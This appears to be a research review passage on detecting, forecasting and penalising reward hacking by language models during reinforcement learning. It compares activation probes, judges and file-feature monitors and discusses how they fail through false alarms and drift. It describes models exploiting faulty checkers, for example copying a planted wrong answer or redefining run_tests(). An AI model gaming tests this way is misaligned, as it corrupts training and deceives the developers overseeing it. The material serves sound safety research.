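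The best comparison of these methods on coding tasks comes from Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HACKTRACE*. They collected 173,561 attempts by Qwen3-8B at competition problems and trained several monitors to recognise shortcuts, including shortcuts that failed. The agent could edit the test file in some attempts and only read it in others. The table gives AUROCs for distinguishing attempts at the same problem.

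| Monitor | Editable tests | Read-only tests | All problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B as a judge | 0.672 | 0.995 | 0.785 |
| 22 simple features of the final files | 0.991 | 0.973 | 0.985 |
| Activations | 0.981 | 0.997 | 0.987 |
| Activations and file features | 0.996 | 0.999 | 0.997 |

Activations alone barely outperformed the simple file features, but combining the two gave a clear improvement. The comparison probably favours the file features, because the labels came from a language model that had read the same files. It also puts judges at a disadvantage, because an 8-billion-parameter model without special training is a weak judge. The prompts told the agent to pass the tests by any means necessary, so its shortcuts may have been unusually blatant.

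Monitors using the activations also detected shortcuts before the agent had finished, with an AUROC of 0.949 three-quarters of the way through its final turn. Early detection could help developers stop a deployed agent before it acts, but it matters less in training, where they can usually wait for the complete response. These monitors learned to recognise shortcuts from labelled examples, so their success is not evidence that a prediction error would reveal them.

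### When reading the answer is enough

A small experiment with Qwen2.5-0.5B shows that a probe may add little. The researcher used GRPO to train the model on sums that it had to work out from left to right. The checker accepted both the correct answer and the number the model would get by treating every minus sign as a plus.

The model never found this loophole on its own, so the researcher printed the wrong answer in the prompt as the result of a previous attempt, added an example that copied it, and lengthened the sums so that honest attempts failed more often. Within about five training steps, the model was copying the printed number every time, and its true accuracy had fallen from 64% to zero.

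A linear probe on the average activation over the response separated hacks from honest answers with an AUROC of 0.998. But a simple string match between the answer and the number in the prompt scored 100%. The size of the answer alone gave an AUROC of 0.98, because adding every term usually produces a larger number.

At the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, the probe's AUROC was only 0.565, which is close to chance. A reading at that point is the same for every response to the prompt, but it might still show that one checkpoint is more likely to hack than another. *Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* (ICML 2026) provides some support for this, reporting that swapping prompt activations between models could transfer or reduce hacking.

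The researcher also tried to produce a less obvious hack by giving credit only to answers that showed several lines of working. The model learned to do the sums rather than write fake working that ended in the printed number, and its accuracy rose from 78% to 91%.

The researcher warns that the study used one very small model, one artificial task and a single run of each experiment, and that a larger model on a realistic task might find better-disguised hacks. The string match also relied on knowing exactly what the hack looked like, but the probe had the same advantage because it learned from labelled hacks.

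The result should not carry over to tasks where no simple program can check the answer. Developers cannot use a string match to tell whether a biography is accurate or whether medical advice just repeats the patient's guess. Without a probe, they would need a person or a language-model judge, so a probe has more to offer here. It may still miss many hacks. In the biography environment of Wong and colleagues, a probe caught 68% of the hacks in its training data but only about 30% of those that emerged during reinforcement learning.

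### Forecasting without activations

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, has tried to forecast hacking from a model's written reasoning. Early in training, a hack may occur only once in thousands of responses, so ordinary sampling often misses it. The researchers therefore fine-tuned a copy of gpt-oss-20b on exploits that included no reasoning, then let it reason before answering. They gave the opening words of this reasoning to the model they were studying, as if it had written them, and let it continue.

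These openings made exploits more common, so each exploit had to count for less:

estimated hack rate = average of E × p/q,

where E is 1 for an exploit and 0 otherwise, p is the probability that the studied model would write that opening itself, and q is the probability that the copy would. If the studied model is 1,000 times less likely to write it, an exploit that follows counts as 1/1,000.

At the first checkpoint, the estimated rate was far too low, at 3 in a billion compared with about 3 in 10,000 from direct sampling. The trend in the estimates was more useful. It predicted which types of exploit would later exceed 10% of responses with an AUROC of 0.90 from the earliest checkpoints, and 1.00 with the next one included.

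That perfect score comes from only 16 cases. Eight of the ten cases in which no exploit took hold came from models that had not trained on exploits, so forecasting mostly meant distinguishing two kinds of training. The researchers also used supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning, so the model did not have to discover exploits itself.

Internal signals, too, might miss early exploits. Of 56 exploits that the researchers found at an early checkpoint, 62.5% followed reasoning with no exploit-related words, and the early exploits generally looked accidental. If they were accidental, the model's activations would probably show no positive prediction error while it wrote them.

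*SimHack* doesn't need the model's reasoning. It tracks how often responses to each prompt are correct, hacking or neither, and learns from earlier runs how these shares change. After ten runs with a 0.6-billion-parameter model, it predicted when hacking would take over in a 4-billion-parameter one. Its typical error was 11%, less than half the 24% error from running the actual training recipe five times and taking the median. The timing therefore varies so much between runs that a warning in one run means little.

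Both forecasts require examples of the hack or a way to recognise it. So did the PRIME score, which rose about 40 steps before sustained hacking. The best remaining argument for looking for a prediction-error signal is that it might require neither.

### Rare hacks and false alarms

Hacks are rare when a warning would be most useful, which makes individual alarms unreliable. Suppose 1% of 10,000 responses are hacks, and a detector catches 90% of the hacks but raises false alarms on 5% of the honest responses. It flags 90 hacks and 495 honest responses, so only about 15% of its flags are correct. If 0.1% of responses are hacks, fewer than 2% of its flags are correct.

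*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports that one detector had an AUROC of 0.879 but raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one when 2% of cases were attacks.

False alarms also accumulate when developers read the signal at every step. If each step of an honest response has an independent 5% chance of setting off the alarm, a ten-step response has a 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40% chance of at least one false alarm. A threshold's false-alarm rate may differ on new data. Gao set thresholds to give 10% false alarms on hijacked-agent tests, but the actual rates were 18.7% to 20.0%.

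Developers don't have to judge each response, though. They can ask whether a checkpoint as a whole produces more flags than it should. If h is the share of hacks, the detector in the example flags a share

f = 0.90h + 0.05(1 − h)

of all responses. This is 5% with no hacks and 5.85% when h is 1%. In a batch of 256 responses, chance alone typically moves the flag rate by about 1.4 percentage points, which hides the difference. With 10,000 responses it moves by only about 0.2 points, so the difference is easy to detect.

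Solving for h gives the hack rate, h = (f − 0.05) / 0.85. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes the general version of this formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator. The developer can use the estimate to decide when to read some responses, though it doesn't identify which ones are hacks.

At 256 responses per training step, collecting 10,000 responses takes about 39 steps, and a fast-spreading hack could become dominant in that time. Responses to the same prompt also resemble one another, so more than 10,000 would be needed. Sampling extra responses from one checkpoint avoids the wait but uses more computing time.

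Averaging over more responses removes only random error. If the false-alarm rate rises from 5% to 5.85% because the model has changed, the result will look the same as a 1% hack rate, no matter how many responses the developer samples.

### When the model changes and the probe does not

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026), fixed probes lost at least 0.05 AUROC in 43% to 54% of cases when the model was fine-tuned. Probes did worse in the small-model experiments in *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026), falling to near chance within 1,500 further training steps.

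Reinforcement learning may cause less drift. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) left reinforcement learning out of its main study because the available checkpoints had barely changed. Their activations had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 with the original model's. However, a run that teaches a model to hack may change the model more.

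A probe's threshold can also become unreliable while its AUROC stays nearly the same. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, found that the AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058 in 18 comparisons, but in one of them the false-alarm rate at a fixed threshold rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. If every score rises by the same amount, the ranking stays the same but more harmless cases cross the threshold.

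Drift is a particular problem for prediction errors. Suppose a developer calculates the error by subtracting a probe's value estimate from the logged reward. If drift lowers every estimate by 0.1, every error rises by 0.1, and rewards look higher relative to the model's expectations than they really are.

One remedy is to run a fixed set of texts through each checkpoint. Because the texts stay the same, any change in the readings must come from a change in the model. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, recommends a similar check of general behaviour every 25 to 50 steps. But a value reading can rise because the model has improved, so developers also need to measure its current success rate. Measuring it with 20 attempts at each of 100 diagnostic prompts takes 2,000 responses. Doing this every 25 steps would add about 31% to the responses generated in a run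 with 256 per step.

Other remedies adjust the probe. Shire and Kim brought the false-alarm rate back to its target by using stored harmless prompts to reset the threshold, which needs no new labels. Duan ran the old and new models on the same texts, learned a map between their activations, and used it to realign the probe. This also needs no labels, and it repaired all 111 failures that needed repair. To monitor for reward hacking, developers should probably use texts unrelated to the training task, because otherwise the map might cancel out the change in the model's expectations that they want to detect.

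Refitting the probe at each checkpoint is the most thorough remedy, but it requires new labels that don't come from the faulty tests. A refitted probe can also stay accurate while the model's behaviour changes. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), the accuracy of refitted probes showed no trend over 2,400 steps of GRPO on code, while the model's own accuracy at recalling the same kind of information fell from 59% to 51%.

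*Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) reports that further training largely restored sparse autoencoders' ability to reconstruct a changed model's activations, but did not always restore the usefulness of their top few features. A developer who relies on one "prediction error" feature would therefore have to check again what it represents.

### Watching a signal or penalising it

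Developers can monitor the signal without changing the reward, and treat an alarm as a reason to pause the run, read some responses and repair the tests. Subtracting the signal from the reward would make it part of what the model learns to optimise, and signals used this way can become less reliable during training. Developers should therefore keep an early-warning signal out of the reward, and use a separate monitor if they want to penalise hacking.

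Wong and colleagues studied how to use such monitors well. They trained Qwen3-4B in their coding, medical chat and biography environments, repeated each experiment with ten random seeds, and compared the results with those from training in the same environments without the loophole.

In the coding environment, the pattern of a monitor's mistakes mattered more than how accurate the monitor was before training. The researchers simulated monitors by randomly flipping some of the true labels. Simulated monitors with 70% or 90% accuracy did at least as well as real probes and judges of equal or higher accuracy.

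Flagging 90% of hacks can be enough to make honest attempts score higher on average. A hack earns 3 points for passing and 0.5 for code that runs. If a flag subtracts 3 points, hacks average 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8. Honest attempts pass about 35% of the time and are falsely flagged 10% of the time, so they average 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25.

Light or infrequent penalties did not stop the hacking. Stronger ones suppressed it better, but in the most extreme set-up 40% of runs ended with a model that gave only wrong answers. Jiang, Li and colleagues also found that light penalties did not stop cheating. With a reward of 1 for passing and a penalty of 0.5 for a detected shortcut, cheating still earned 0.5, while an honest failure earned nothing. Cheating made up 81% of passing solutions under that penalty, compared with 1% to 5% under penalties of 2 or 10.

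Training on easier problems reduced reward hacking even without a monitor. All ten runs led to hacking when the model could initially solve 20% of the training problems, but only six did when it could solve 49%, and hacking began about 70 steps later on average. This is likely because honest answers earned reward more often, so training reinforced them more relative to the hack. Changing the mix of problems is also much simpler than building an internal monitor.

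Combining these lessons with better judges reduced hacking in the medical environment to the level seen in training without the loophole. In the biography environment, the improved judge cut hacking by 86 percentage points, while the improved probe cut it by only 9. These results come from one small model and loopholes the researchers knew about. The researchers stress that monitoring does not replace careful environment design.

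### A first real test

The same coding environment would suit a first test of prediction errors, because its code is public and the loophole is known. Experimenters could train Qwen3-4B under three conditions, with the same ten seeds in each:

- The loophole is open.
- The loophole is closed and everything else is the same.
- The loophole is closed, but partway through training the prompts begin to include a hint about the right algorithm, so that honest rewards jump suddenly.

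Honest learning is usually gradual, so without the last condition, a detector that responded to any sudden gain would look like a detector of hacking.

Before training, the experimenters would fit a value probe to honest solutions to other problems. They would check that the resulting error signal passes the tests that distinguish it from reward, value and surprisal, then fix the layer, the threshold and the alarm rule. During training, they would log the reward and the value estimate at the end of the prompt, after each block of code and at the end of the response. They would not use any signal to set the reward, choose training data or decide whether to stop. Every 25 steps, they would run a stored set of honest solutions, failures and hacks through the model to measure drift.

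Experimenters should compare the signal with methods that don't require knowledge of the loophole: the reward curve, the advantages, hidden tests, a general judge, and the errors of a critic that they train alongside the model but do not use. They should also compare it with a search for code that redefines run_tests(), a classifier trained on known hacks, and the forecasts of EleutherAI and *SimHack*, to show how well a developer who knew the loophole could do.

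The genuine tests would determine when hacking began, for example when hacks first made up 5% of responses over ten steps.

| Question | Result in favour | Result against |
|---|---|---|
| Is the warning early? | It comes before hacking begins and before the other methods' warnings | The reward curve or the judge gives as much notice |
| Is it specific to hacks? | The signal stays quiet when honest rewards jump | The hint sets off the alarm too |
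| Does it add anything? | Forecasts improve when they include the signal | The other methods do as well without it |
| Does it survive drift? | The warning remains after recalibration | Resetting the threshold removes it |
| Does the expectation matter? | The full error beats reward or value alone | Either part does as well |

If the signal came before the best competing method in at least nine of the ten runs with the loophole, luck would be an unlikely explanation, since it would produce such a result only about 1% of the time. False alarms are harder to rule out. Even if the alarm never went off in the ten runs with the loophole closed and no hint, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 26% per run. By Gao's formula, it would take at least 59 such runs without an alarm to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5%.

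If the signal did well, the experimenters could repeat the test in the medical chat environment with the same probe and alarm rule. They could still identify wrong answers using the physicians' reference answers, but not by string matching.
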